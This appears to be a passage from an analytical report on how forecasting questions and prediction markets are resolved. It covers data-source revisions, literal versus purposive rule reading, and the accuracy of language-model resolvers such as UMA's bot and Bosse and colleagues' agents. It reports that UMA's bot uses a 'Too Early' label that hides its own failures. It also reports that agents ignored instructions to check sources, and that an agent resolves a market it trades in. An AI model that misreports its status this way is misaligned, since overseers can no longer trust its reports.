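ACLED, the conflict database that ForecastBench uses, regularly revises its old data and lists dozens of additions and known gaps. On June 17, 2025, for example, it added 13,802 events and at least 24,000 deaths to its records of the war in Ukraine, going back to February 2022. Spread evenly over those 40 months, that is about 345 extra events a month, which could easily change the answer to a question with a fixed threshold.

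ForecastBench's ACLED questions compare a recent event count with an earlier average, so an update that raises both in proportion doesn't change the answer, provided the script recalculates the average. The comparison fails when ACLED's coverage changes in only one of the two periods. In June 2025, ACLED lost a partner that supplied data mainly from northern Benin, a region with about 65% of the country's recorded events. If Benin had a steady 20 events every 30 days and ACLED now missed 65% of them, it would record 7, and every question comparing that count with the old average would resolve NO even though the violence hadn't changed. In Somalia, a new network of local informants raised the weekly count by about 50% from June 2025, which makes the same kind of question more likely to resolve YES.

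ACLED sometimes fills a gap much later. In March 2025 it lost a partner that contributed about 20% of its events in Nigeria, and it published the missing data for March to September a year later. Suppose a question resolves YES if the count for April 2025 is above an earlier average of 380 events, and the true count was 390. ACLED would at first have shown about 312, so the question would have resolved NO. Once the missing data was added in March 2026, the answer would have changed to YES.

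Smaller delays are routine. One partner in Brazil delivers its reports one to three months late, so the data always undercount events in the latest three months. Questions with a 30-day horizon will therefore tend to get too many provisional NOs.

Data sources also change their definitions. The log in ACLED's *Data update* includes corrections that brought its Brazil data into line with its global methodology and reduced the country's count of armed clashes. A forecaster who correctly predicted the count under the old method could lose points even though the events themselves had not changed.

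A question on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, about deaths in the Asia-Pacific region in 2026 addresses most of these problems in advance. Its criteria name the ACLED file, the column to add up, and the first and last weeks to include. They set January 12, 2027 as the earliest download date, which leaves 11 days for late reports after the last week ends, but they set no latest date. ACLED plans to add about 120 events a month to its Myanmar records, going back to 2021. If it does so in mid-January, the total may depend on which day the resolver downloads the file.

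If a question doesn't say how to handle revisions, a script uses whatever is in the file when it runs, so two people can run the same code on different days and get different answers. Because a market pays out only once, it should use the figure available on a fixed date, set late enough for the usual late reports to arrive.

A benchmark can rescore its questions, and Karger and colleagues want each one to resolve eventually to its "final true value". That is a good reason to use the latest figures when a source has corrected an error or added late reports. But when the source has changed its definitions or lost a partner, the new numbers no longer measure what forecasters predicted, so the benchmark should keep the figures from before the change, or annul the question if there are none.

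### The letter of the rule or its purpose

The shutdown market resolved according to the literal wording of its rule, and many traders thought the result was absurd. Squiffs and Capozzalo defend it, arguing that anyone betting a significant amount can spend two minutes reading the rules. Some traders presumably did, and bought NO on November 12 for a few cents. Paying the other side would have taken money from the people who had understood the contract. Literal resolution is also easier to automate, since a script can check a web page but can't work out what the rule's author wanted to measure.

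Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, takes the opposite view in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. In his account, traders who had correctly predicted the end of the shutdown lost because of a website administrator's delay. He warns that prices then reflect both the chance of the event and traders' guesses about how the question will be resolved. The president had already signed the bill by 11 p.m. on November 12, so a price of 72 cents at that hour was mostly a forecast of when the website would be updated.

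The same objection applies to tests of forecasting skill. Someone who gave November 12 a 95% chance gets a Brier score of 0.90 on that question, despite being right about the shutdown. Such errors don't cancel out over many questions, because on questions about whether something will happen by a certain date, a slow source can turn a YES into a NO but hardly ever the reverse.

Bosse and colleagues use both principles at different stages. During screening, an agent must consider whether a technicality could make a question resolve against its "spirit". Once a question is in the set, they instruct the resolver to be "extremely literal" and to put the criteria above any reasonable interpretation of the question. This division is sensible for rules based on data, because a writer can change the wording without hurting anyone before a question opens, while every later appeal to the rule's purpose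 helps one side at the other's expense.

Reading a question literally helps little, though, when its text has a gap. In the Strategy dispute, the research arm of the crypto firm Galaxy argued that platforms should lock the criteria when a market opens. Locking them would have stopped Polymarket from adding its note, but someone would still have had to decide whether late proof counted. The rule needs to name that person in advance or provide for annulment.

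Adding more sources can create a new problem, because the sources may disagree. Hall gives the example of Polymarket's contract on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, on which people traded more than $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Official information pointed to Maduro, but a consensus of credible reporting pointed to the opposition. A script could apply either standard if the rule ranked them. But the ranking determines whether the market is on who won the most votes or on whom the authorities declare the winner, so traders need to know the ranking before they bet.

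## How a language-model resolver works

A script reads a value that its programmer chose in advance. A language-model resolver starts with the text of the question and has to find the evidence, judge whether the criteria allow it, and work out what it shows. Developers divide this work in different ways, but the steps are much the same. Take a question from Bosse and colleagues' set: whether Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket would lift off on a second orbital mission between October 15 and December 31, 2025, in UTC. A careful resolver would:

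1. Restate the question with explicit dates. A lift-off in Florida at 11 p.m. on December 31 would be too late, because it would already be 4 a.m. on January 1 in UTC.
2. Search for evidence. The query should include the months, because articles about the rocket's first flight contain many of the same words.
3. Read the full pages. A search result with the headline "New Glenn to launch Sunday" only describes a plan, and the launch may have slipped.
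4. Check whether the criteria admit each source. If they require an announcement from the company, a spectator's video isn't enough.
5. Compare the evidence with every condition. If the criteria mention only lift-off, a rocket that explodes a minute later still counts.
6. Return YES or NO with reasons, or decline because it is too early or the evidence is inadequate.

The simplest way to do the second step is to search once. Kota's program puts the words "What is the result of this question" before each question's text and sends them to the search engine Exa. It keeps up to 10 sources published no later than a day after the market's resolution date. The language models receive the titles, dates and highlights, and they can't search again. Kota wanted every model to have the same evidence, so that differences between their answers would come from reasoning rather than searching. The method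 is cheap and easy to repeat, but if the official source is missing from the results, the model can't look for it. A web agent can, because it chooses each search after reading the results of the last one.

### Rewriting the question

Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a prototype with three modules. The developers tested it, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 1,660 Polymarket questions that had already resolved, each with more than $100,000 in trading volume.

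A "question transformer" rewrites the market's question to include the dates and context that a search needs. An information-gathering module then uses an AI search service, such as Perplexity, to find sources. It downloads the full pages that the service cites instead of using its excerpts, so people can check the answer against the same text that the model read. A fact-extraction module reasons through those pages and returns the outcome and a record of its reasoning.

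The rewriting was added because the model often lost track of whether a page was published before or after the event in question. An article from March 28 that calls a bill "likely to pass this week" doesn't show that the bill passed, but a model can easily miss this if neither the question nor the article gives a full date. Chainlink found that explicit dates consistently improved the answers, but it doesn't report by how much.

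Rewriting the question can also introduce errors. If the module changes "by March 31" to "on March 31", the resolver will answer the wrong question. It would be safer to search with the rewritten version and decide the verdict using the original criteria.

Explicit dates weren't enough for questions that involve counting or ordering events. Chainlink's examples include whether Elon Musk tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, and whether an interest-rate rise came before or after a GDP report. To answer the first, a resolver needs every relevant tweet, and journalists rarely list them all. If Musk tweeted four times but the search finds only three, the resolver will answer NO instead of YES. A program that reads the posts from a data feed would count them better than a language model reading news articles.

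### Code for prices and scores, search for the rest

UMA, whose oracle settles most Polymarket questions, built a bot that can use either method. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) describes an earlier bot, from around mid-2024, that ran on a local computer and scraped web pages for answers. UMA dropped it because it was slow and right only about 60% of the time.

The replacement, the Optimistic Truth Bot, started in March 2025. In *Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot*, UMA (2025) explains that the first version sent a single request to Perplexity. That version sometimes invented facts and was poor at prices and scores. The developers added an overseer to check the answers, and then a component that writes code.

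In the version from July 2025, a router labels each question as being about a price, a sports result or something else. Price and sports questions go to the "Code-Runner", which writes a short Python program to fetch the closing price from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance or the final score from a sports data service. The program converts UTC to the market's local time and has 60 seconds to finish. Other questions go to Perplexity, which has to give a direct answer with links. A filter then deletes every sentence without a link, but the remaining sentences can still link to pages that don't support them. If the label is uncertain, the router uses both methods.

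The overseer checks the answer's format and dates and compares the answer with the market price. If it finds a problem, it sends the question back with a short hint, such as "timezone wrong", which the router adds to the next prompt. After four failed rounds, the overseer can mark the market "Too Early", wait five minutes and start again.

The bot can answer Yes, No, 50-50 or "Too Early". "Too Early" is important in practice because more than 80% of disputes are about timing, according to *UMA's AI Experiment* (UMA, 2025). But the bot uses this same label whether the event is still undecided or the bot has failed four times to produce an answer that the overseer accepts.

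One Polymarket question was how many times Donald Trump would say "steel mill" at a rally in Pittsburgh. The bot had to find the right livestream, get a usable transcript and count the mentions. If no good transcript exists, waiting another five minutes is unlikely to help, and "Too Early" is misleading when the rally ended hours ago.

The bot also ran only after a person had proposed an answer to the oracle. A proposal strongly suggests that the evidence exists, so the bot's record is a poor test of whether it could determine on its own when a question is ready to resolve.

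### The market price as a check

The overseer marks an answer "UNSAFE" if the market price implies a probability of 85% or more for the opposite outcome. If $p$ is the price of a YES share in dollars, a NO answer is unsafe when $p \geq 0.85$, and a YES answer is unsafe when $p \leq 0.15$.

The check works because traders have usually seen the outcome by the time a market is ready to resolve. Suppose a question is whether bitcoin closed above $100,000. It closed at $104,000, but a faulty data feed reports $10,400. The Code-Runner's program runs without an error and returns NO in the correct format, so its output doesn't reveal the mistake. But YES shares are trading at 99 cents, so the overseer rejects the answer.

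A price of 85 cents is weaker evidence than it may seem, though. Suppose the solver (the component that produces the answer) is right with probability $a$, whether the truth is YES or NO, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the traders. If the market gives the opposite answer a probability of $m$, and that probability is well calibrated, the odds that the solver is right are:

$$\frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{1-m}{m}$$

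If a solver is right 90% of the time and the market gives 85% to the opposite answer, the solver still has a 61% chance of being right. With the market at 97%, that chance falls to 22%. A disagreement near the threshold is therefore a good reason to look again but not to adopt the traders' answer, and this is how the bot behaves. However, if the solver keeps returning the same correct answer, the overseer can keep blocking it until the price moves.

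The check also does little to settle disagreements about wording. In the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin sale, one trader bought YES shares at an average of about 70 cents, a price at which the overseer would have accepted either answer. When traders share a misreading, the check can block the correct answer. The contract on the government shutdown ending on November 12 peaked at 97 cents, so the check would have blocked a NO at that moment, although the market later resolved NO.

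UMA was also considering starting the bot once the market odds crossed a threshold, so that it wouldn't have to wait for a human proposal. But this would give the price two roles in a process that is supposed to establish the facts independently, and a trader who can move the price could then influence both when the bot runs and the price check. Researchers who write their own benchmark questions can't use the price check unless someone runs a market on those questions.

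### Three agents and a tiebreaker

Bosse and colleagues give each question, whatever its type, to three web agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, two with the same prompt and one with a different prompt. The agents use ReAct, a method in which the model reasons about what it needs, takes an action such as a web search, reads the result and repeats. If all three agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise, an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 breaks the tie, as it did for 131 of the 1,499 questions.

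Under the published prompt, the agent must return three things, the first of which is the resolution, as True or False. The agent must read the criteria literally, look for the source named there, and not stop when a search snippet suggests an answer.

The agent also has to write a "bullet-proof" argument for its verdict, which should convince even someone who "just lost a bunch of money" on the question and is looking for a loophole. The agent must include its links and quote every Google search word for word so that others can repeat them. This is especially useful when the agent has compiled a list, because readers can see from the searches what it may have missed.

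Finally, the agent has to describe the weaknesses of its answer. It should imagine that its argument contains exactly one subtle mistake and say where that mistake might be. Bosse and colleagues tell the agent that its score depends on both its accuracy and how easy its errors are to spot. A reviewer can then start with the weakest step instead of repeating all the research.

An agent that follows this prompt has no obvious way to annul a question, because the resolution has to be True or False and any reasons for annulment go in the section on weaknesses. This may partly explain why the Gemini agents would have annulled nothing. All five annulments in the full set came from Opus 4.5. Bosse and colleagues blame Gemini's tendency to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allow the source. Both explanations could be true. A separate "cannot resolve" option would at least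 let an agent report the problem to the program that collects the verdicts.

Gemini relied on snippets despite an explicit instruction not to. Bosse and colleagues found that the model generally followed instructions poorly and that its users have to work around this. Since a careful prompt doesn't guarantee that an agent will resolve questions carefully, someone has to read the agent's searches to find out what it did.

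### Showing that something did not happen

A single reliable report of a launch is enough to resolve the New Glenn question YES. Resolving it NO is harder, because the resolver has to conclude from a lack of evidence that the event didn't happen. That is easy for an event everyone would hear about, and Bosse and colleagues give the example of a US attack on Greenland.

Let $q$ be the probability that the event happened, as estimated before the search, and $d$ the probability that the search would find it if it had. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the event happened anyway is:

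$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d) + (1-q)}$$

About 29% of the questions in the set resolved YES, so $q \approx 0.3$. Suppose a search finds nothing. If it would have found a real event 99% of the time, the chance that the event happened anyway is about 0.4%. If it would have found the event only half the time, the chance is about 18%. A resolver that answered NO to a hundred questions of the second kind would get about 18 wrong, even though each answer would look reasonable.

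One question from the set shows the problem. It is whether OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, would add at least five Venezuela-related people or entities to its main sanctions list between October 15 and December 31, 2025. Only additions under two particular executive orders count. A resolver might work through it as follows:

1. It sets the window in UTC and notes the threshold of five and the two orders.
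2. It searches for news of Venezuela-related sanctions. Suppose it finds two additions.
3. It opens the articles, which may not state the legal basis for each addition.
4. It looks for OFAC's own list, because news coverage may be incomplete.
5. It goes through every addition in the window, keeps those under the two orders, decides which are related to Venezuela, and counts them.
6. It answers YES if there are five or more. It answers NO only if it has seen all the additions, and otherwise declines.

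An agent that stops after the third step has found two additions but hasn't shown that there were no others. The Gemini agents got this question wrong, and Bosse and colleagues explain that finding no Google results doesn't show that OFAC added nobody. The fourth step was difficult for the agents available to them because almost all the tools they had tried, except OpenAI's Operator, struggled with search forms, long PDF files and click-to-load pages. Agents usually coped because most facts appear in several places, but a full list of sanctions additions may appear only in the official database.

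Better browsing would help with the OFAC question, but less with another question in the set, on whether the EU or Italy would formalize financing or publish a tender for an East African extension of the Blue-Raman undersea cable. Several institutions could do either, and no single list would necessarily cover them all. The question's author could have made it much easier to resolve by naming one tender website and stating that the question resolves NO if no notice appears there by the deadline. A resolver could then check one page instead of having to prove that nothing had happened anywhere.

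### Screening questions before they open

Bosse and colleagues avoid many hard resolutions by discarding most of their draft questions. Their system started with 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. Agents turned these into 14,073 draft questions with full resolution criteria. Other agents graded the drafts for quality, ambiguity and resolvability, and the system kept only those with the top grade on all three. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about 11% of the drafts.

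The top grade for resolvability is "very certainly yes", which corresponds to the 95% threshold mentioned earlier. The grading agent works months before the answer exists, and it has to assume that the future resolver will have the same tools and a similar budget. If the agent can't open a source today, it should expect the resolver to fail as well.

The resolution criteria don't always have to name an exact source. For a question on whether the Dalai Lama will die by a certain date, "credible reporting" is enough, because major newspapers would certainly cover his death. A question about global AI investment "according to a report published by Gartner, McKinsey, or similar" is unsuitable, because nobody knows whether such a report will appear. To assess ambiguity, the grading agent estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely 10 people reading the question and the source would be to agree.

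FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* argues that checking a question is much easier than writing a good one, so it makes sense to write many and keep few. That is convincing for a benchmark, where discarding questions does little harm. But the screening isn't perfect. It passed the OFAC question and the two questions whose permitted sources didn't publish the necessary data. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the questions rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise unlikely to resolve successfully.

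The OFAC case suggests one reason for these misses. An agent can confirm that the sanctions list exists and loads, but the difficulty appears only later, when a resolver has to show that something is not on the list. A stronger rehearsal would have the agent resolve the same question for an earlier period, such as July to September, and compare its answer with the official record.

Because of screening, the resolver in this study handled only questions that a similar agent had judged easy to resolve, so its error rate could be much higher on the other 89% of drafts. A prediction market could not easily be this selective, because traders want markets on whatever is in the news.

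The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts* reports that Kalshi's internal agent Harrison, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, reviews draft contracts and recommends either changes or one of more than 500 templates. One employee typically fills in the template and another reviews it. Trading starts one or two hours later. Kalshi also pays a bounty to users who find flaws in a contract.

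Some flaws are easy to miss even with this much checking. Kalshi had a market on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call in January 2026. The executive said "Warner Brothers", and Kalshi settled the market as NO. A language model that read a transcript could have returned YES if the transcriber had used the company's usual spelling, "Warner Bros". The criteria for a question like this need to state whether the recording or the transcript counts, and whether "Brothers" is an acceptable way to say "Bros".

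### What platforms use in 2026

Harrison also helps resolve Kalshi's markets, but its answer is advisory. One employee enters an outcome and a second makes an independent determination. Harrison then checks whether both match its own suggestion, according to The Paypers. Harder cases, such as a Supreme Court ruling, get an extra review that can include Kalshi's chief regulatory officer. This description comes from co-founder Luana Lopes Lara's June 15 interview with Bloomberg, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts*. Harrison is most useful as a check if the employees decide before they see its suggestion, because their agreement means less if the suggestion could have influenced them.

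UMA's bot was advisory too when the project described it in 2025. It posted recommendations on X, while people submitted the actual proposals. UMA said it wanted the bot to submit proposals itself once it was accurate enough, with people still able to dispute them.

Since then, it has become harder for any newcomer to propose answers on Polymarket. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) explains that Polymarket can restrict a market to approved proposers, whom UMA selects by their past accuracy. In the first month of the restriction, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%. Excluding careless proposers may therefore have achieved much of the improvement that UMA had hoped to get from AI. The list of approved proposers, which had 177 entries in November 2025, consists of blockchain addresses, so it doesn't show whether a proposer privately uses a language model.

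Polymarket's new V2 contracts keep this arrangement. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes how those contracts connect to UMA's oracle, which still relies on proposals and disputes and allows lists of approved proposers. Even if the Optimistic Truth Bot were an approved proposer, its answer would become final only if nobody disputed it in time.

Metaculus lets automated verdicts stand, but only in MiniBench, a small series of two-week tournaments for forecasting bots (Metaculus, 2026). Each tournament has about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. Programs create and resolve the questions, so their output determines the scores and the prize money. Metaculus expects the results to be slightly noisier than those of its main bot tournament, and its *MiniBench* page acknowledges some loss of question quality.

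Resolution can be fully automated without a language model giving the verdict. Earlier MiniBench questions came from public data such as FRED and stock prices, which a script can read. Metaculus' administrators still resolve the public questions on the main site. Metaculus (2023) asked when AI would resolve its binary questions, and the question has resolved NO for 2025. The 60 forecasters put the chance at 70% by 2030 and 85% by 2035.

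On Manifold, where people bet with play money, an AI agent can make the final decision on a market that it created. Terminator2, an autonomous agent, opened a market on whether an AI agent would earn a return of more than 10% on prediction markets by the end of 2026. According to the description, Terminator2 will resolve the market itself, based on credible public evidence, and has "skin in the game" because its own trading could make the answer YES.

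Manifold also uses AI to clarify a market's criteria. In February 2026, an AI-written summary of one of Terminator2's comments appeared as a clarification under the market's description. According to the summary, the 10% return must come from trading, not from loans or bonuses, and the agent must make its own decisions. An error in such a summary could change what traders think they are betting on before any resolver looks at the evidence.

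## How often language-model resolvers are wrong, and what errors do to scores

Measuring how often a resolver is wrong requires a second set of answers to compare with its own. Bosse and colleagues hired an expert forecaster to produce one. Most other tests use the outcomes that prediction markets recorded. This is much cheaper, but it counts a resolver as wrong whenever it disagrees with an incorrect market outcome.

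### A hundred questions checked by hand

Bosse and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from their set of 1,499, and the expert carefully resolved them. The automated verdict was wrong on four. One YES should have been NO, one NO should have been YES, and the expert would have annulled the other two questions.

Four in 100 is 4%, but the published estimate is 4.9%. Bosse and colleagues start by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then update on the sample. With $k$ errors in $n$ questions, this gives an average estimate of:

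$$\frac{k+1}{n+2} = \frac{5}{102} \approx 4.9\%$$

The 95% interval for the error rate is 1.6% to 9.8%. For the full set, that means between 24 and 147 wrong outcomes, with a central estimate of about 73.

The 4.9% combines wrong answers to valid questions with failures to annul invalid ones. The resolver got two of the 97 valid questions wrong, or about 2%, and failed to annul two of the three invalid ones. Three questions are far too few to give a rate, but the full set also suggests that the resolver annuls too rarely. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions needed annulling, with an interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. That is about 58 questions in the full set, or at least 16 at the low end of the interval, but the resolver annulled only five.

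Disagreements between agents give a lower limit on their error rate without any human check. Two of the three Gemini agents had identical prompts, yet they disagreed on 70 of the 1,499 questions. At least one of them was wrong each time, so they made at least 35 errors each on average, or 2.3%. The true rate is higher if they were ever both wrong on the same question.

These figures are good for a first attempt, but they come from questions that passed strict screening, and a single expert supplied the reference answers. If the expert and the resolver misread a question in the same way, the resolver's answer counted as correct.

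### Markets as the answer key

Chainlink's prototype, which ran on GPT-4o, matched Polymarket's recorded outcome on 89.3% of 1,660 markets, leaving about 178 mismatches. It matched 99.7% of sports markets, where a finished game has an official score, but only 85.0% of cryptocurrency markets and 84.3% of political ones. Chainlink attributes the weaker results to complicated price thresholds and to political developments that had no clear end.

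With 1,660 markets, the sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points either way. The choice of markets matters more. All were heavily traded, so journalists had probably covered most of the events. Chainlink also doesn't mention excluding markets that ended before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so some of the outcomes may have been in its training data, which can't happen with new events. Kota tried to avoid this problem by using only markets that closed on or after May 1, 2025.

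UMA puts the accuracy of its first bot at about 60% but doesn't give the number of markets. In June 2025, UMA reported results for its successor, the Optimistic Truth Bot, from more than 3,000 markets. The successor was right on about 78% of them, and on 95% when UMA excluded 50-50 splits and "Too Early" cases.

The exclusions must have been large. Suppose both percentages describe the same sample, and UMA left out a share $x$ of it, on which the bot was right with probability $r$. Then:

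$$0.78 = 0.95(1-x) + rx \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{0.17}{0.95 - r} \geq 0.18$$

The 95% figure therefore excludes at least 18% of the markets, or more than 500, and the share is larger if the bot got any of them right. UMA attributes the gap to the bot's tendency to wait when it can't fully defend an answer. Waiting too long delays a payout, while answering YES too soon can pay the wrong people, so the 78% understates how well the bot would work for a market that can tolerate delays. But the 95% leaves out the decision about whether to answer or wait, which causes most of the disputes on UMA's oracle.

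The bot's results also varied by subject. It reached 99.3% on sports and asset prices, where it could usually run code, but only 72% on "mention markets" about whether someone would say a particular word, even with the "Too Early" cases excluded. These results partly reflect traders' judgment, because the bot UMA describes rejects answers that the market price strongly contradicts.

UMA compares its bot with a human record of 98.2%, which it defines as the share of proposals that nobody disputed. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports this number as the accuracy of human answers, but a wrong answer counts as a success if nobody disputes it within two hours. The human error rate could therefore be higher than 1.8%, or lower, since some disputed proposals are right, so we can't tell from this number how far the bot was behind people.

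### Newer measurements

GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and the models available to UMA in early 2025 are no longer leading models. The best comparison between model generations is in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026), which tested five models on the same 259 Polymarket markets. All of these markets had resolved after users disputed the proposed outcome. Each model was told to use only information from before UMA's decision. It searched the web and answered three times, and the majority answer counted.

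DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA's final decision on 89.6% of the markets, Alibaba's Qwen Max on 89.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 88.0%. GPT-4o, the model in Chainlink's test, agreed on 78.4%, and a version of it made for searching agreed on 71.4%. The newer models' agreement rates were about 10 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's on the same questions.

A result of almost 90% on disputed markets isn't necessarily more impressive than 89.3% on ordinary ones, because disputed markets aren't necessarily hard to resolve. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the challenges in their data were against proposals made before the specified resolution time. Once that time has passed, the answer may be obvious.

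UMA's decision can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a market with about $7 million in trading volume on whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April 2025. No qualifying agreement existed, but the market resolved YES. A model that correctly answered NO would be marked wrong in this kind of test.

Running a model again can fail to catch errors. Claude gave the same answer all three times on 248 of the 259 markets, yet it disagreed with UMA on 31. Since its answers varied on only 11 markets, they were the same every time in at least 20 of the 31 disagreements. In those cases, asking Claude again would not have revealed the problem, whether Claude or UMA was wrong.

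*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tests a related skill, answering questions about recent news. It covers 12,600 answers, with 150 questions asked a day for 14 days. Average accuracy was 88.1%, and the best models reached about 95%. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong on about one question in 22, and GPT-5 on about one in seven. A resolver needs this skill too, but a question about a news story has an answer somewhere in the press. Most forecasting questions, however, resolve NO, often without an article reporting it.

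Newer models don't always do better at web research. In June 2026, FutureSearch published model scores on 169 web-research tasks that used stored pages. At the high effort setting, Opus 4.8 scored 0.502, below the older Opus 4.5 at 0.548. At the low setting, Opus 4.5 scored 0.537 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.463, which fits Bosse and colleagues' impression that Opus was the more careful resolver.

FutureSearch has also used newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, as forecasters on a set of 2,386 questions. Its leaderboard doesn't give an error rate for the outcomes used to score them. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes when resolving questions than the systems of 2025, but the published measurements don't show how many fewer.

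### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The tests differ in their questions, who supplied the reference answers, and what counted as a mistake. The last column gives the accuracy of a resolver that always answers NO.

| Test | Questions | Reference answer | Accuracy | Always NO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | 100, from a screened set | One expert | About 95% | About 71% |
| Chainlink | 1,660 large Polymarket markets | Market outcome | 89.3% | Not published |
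| UMA, first bot | Polymarket markets, number not published | Not stated | About 60% | Not published |
| UMA, Optimistic Truth Bot | Over 3,000 markets, mainly Polymarket | Market outcome | 78%, or 95% with exclusions | Not published |
| Kota, best single model | 1,189 Kalshi markets | Market outcome | 82.4% | 59.0% |
| Wen and colleagues, best model | 259 disputed Polymarket markets | UMA's final decision | 89.6% | Not published |

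The mix of subjects alone can change the order. Based on Chainlink's results for each category, its resolver would be 92.0% accurate on a set split evenly between sports and politics, but 85.8% accurate if one market in ten were sports and the rest politics.

The base rate matters just as much in judging a resolver. Always answering NO would have been wrong on about 29% of Bosse and colleagues' questions, going by the resolver's own verdicts. A resolver with a 4.9% error rate makes about five-sixths fewer mistakes than that. The best single model in Kota's study makes 57% fewer mistakes than always answering NO would on the same questions.

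Chainlink's 89.3% can't be converted in this way without knowing what share of its markets resolved NO. If half did, the prototype removed 79% of the mistakes that always answering NO would make. If 80% did, it removed less than half of them. The share could be above half because Polymarket often splits one event into many markets, such as one for each candidate in an election, and at most one of those can normally resolve YES. Any future test should report this share, and preferably the accuracy on YES and NO questions separately.

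### The mistakes that keep coming back

Timing causes errors in nearly every system. Chainlink found that GPT-4o failed to track when a page was written relative to the event, and the gap between UMA's 78% and 95% comes largely from deciding whether an answer is due yet. Bosse and colleagues avoided that decision by running their resolver between January 15 and 22, 2026, two weeks after the last deadline in their set, when "too early" could no longer be the right answer. Their error rate therefore excludes premature resolutions, which can occur in a live market. People also make timing errors, as the premature proposals in Liu and colleagues' data show.

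Resolvers also tend to accept a search snippet as if it were the source. Bosse and colleagues warn their forecasting agents about this with the example of a Ukrainian debt figure, which the website Trading Economics gives as 1.84 billion hryvnia and the International Monetary Fund gives as 7 billion. Both sources are reputable, but they use different definitions. A resolver that copies the first number it finds could be off by a factor of nearly four, even if the snippet is accurate.

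Snippets also help explain the missing annulments, because an agent that has found a plausible figure elsewhere has no reason to check whether the permitted source publishes one. The unfounded YES or NO that results looks the same in the record as a well-founded one.

When a resolver has to search a database that needs clicks or search terms, such as OFAC's sanctions list, or check for an event that few people would report, its errors are mostly NOs that should have been YES. This is because a poor search is more likely to miss something that happened than to turn up false evidence of something that didn't.

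A resolver that searches badly and falls back on NO can still have high accuracy. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve NO. Their examples include EU policy deadlines and labour agreements at Canada Post. Such a resolver will get nearly all of these questions right and fail only on the few where the institution moved quickly, which are also the ones where a good forecaster could have stood out.

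### What random errors do to a Brier score

Suppose a resolver records the wrong outcome with probability $e$, regardless of the question or the forecast. Let $d$ be the distance between a forecast and the true outcome, so that a forecast of 80% on an event that happens has a distance of 0.2. If the resolver is right, the squared error is $d^2$. If it is wrong, the forecast is $1-d$ away from the recorded outcome. The expected squared error is:

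$$(1-e)d^2 + e(1-d)^2 = d^2 + e(1-2d)$$

Averaging over all the questions gives the expected Brier score:

$$B_{\text{recorded}} = B + e(1-2m)$$

Here $B$ is the score with correct outcomes and $m$ is the mean absolute error, the average of the distances $d$. Errors worsen the scores of good forecasters most. At an error rate of 5%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.05 instead of zero. Someone who always answers 50% has $m = 0.5$ and scores 0.25 whatever the error rate.

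Resolution errors can even reverse a ranking. A second forecaster who always assigns 95% to the true outcome scores 0.0025 when every question is resolved correctly, which is worse than the perfect forecaster's 0. If 5% of the resolutions are wrong, the second forecaster's expected score is 0.0475, which is better than the perfect forecaster's 0.05.

For real forecasters, $m$ is rarely published, but there is a shortcut for anyone who is well calibrated. If events given a probability $p$ happen with that frequency, the expected squared error is $p(1-p)$ and the expected distance is $2p(1-p)$, exactly twice as much. Replacing $m$ with $2B$ gives:

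$$B_{\text{recorded}} = e + (1-4e)B$$

Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on Bosse and colleagues' questions and GPT-5 scored 0.149. If 5% of the outcomes were wrong, correcting them would lower the scores to about 0.105 and 0.124. If 2% were wrong, which is closer to what the expert found on valid questions, the corrected scores would be about 0.124 and 0.140. These estimates are rough because neither model is perfectly calibrated.

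Random errors therefore make both models look worse than they are and shrink the better model's lead, from 0.019 to 0.015 in the first case. Comparing scores across benchmarks is riskier, because a model that scores 0.134 with an error-prone resolver may be a better forecaster than one that scores 0.125 on equally hard questions resolved by an error-free script.

Smaller gaps between forecasters' scores take more questions to detect. In the earlier example of an event with a 70% chance, distinguishing a forecaster who says 70% from one who says 60% took about 340 questions. If the resolver is wrong 5% of the time, it records YES on 68% of such questions. The expected gap between the two forecasters' scores then falls from 0.01 to 0.006, and the number of questions needed rises to about 970. At a 2% error rate, the number needed is about 480.

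This is often still worthwhile, because a program can resolve 970 questions with much less human work than people need to resolve 340. A benchmark can compensate for random errors by asking more questions. A market can't, because each wrong outcome takes money from particular traders, who don't get it back when later contracts are resolved correctly.

### Forecasting the resolver instead of the event

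The Brier score is calculated from the recorded outcome, so a forecaster who knows how the resolver errs can do better by predicting the record. Let $a$ be the probability that the resolver records YES when the true answer is NO, and $b$ the probability that it records NO when the true answer is YES. Someone who believes that the event has probability $p$ should report:

$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

If both error rates are 5%, a forecaster who believes an event is 95% likely should forecast 90.5%. A forecaster who is certain it will happen should forecast 95%, and one who believes it is 50% likely should still forecast 50%.

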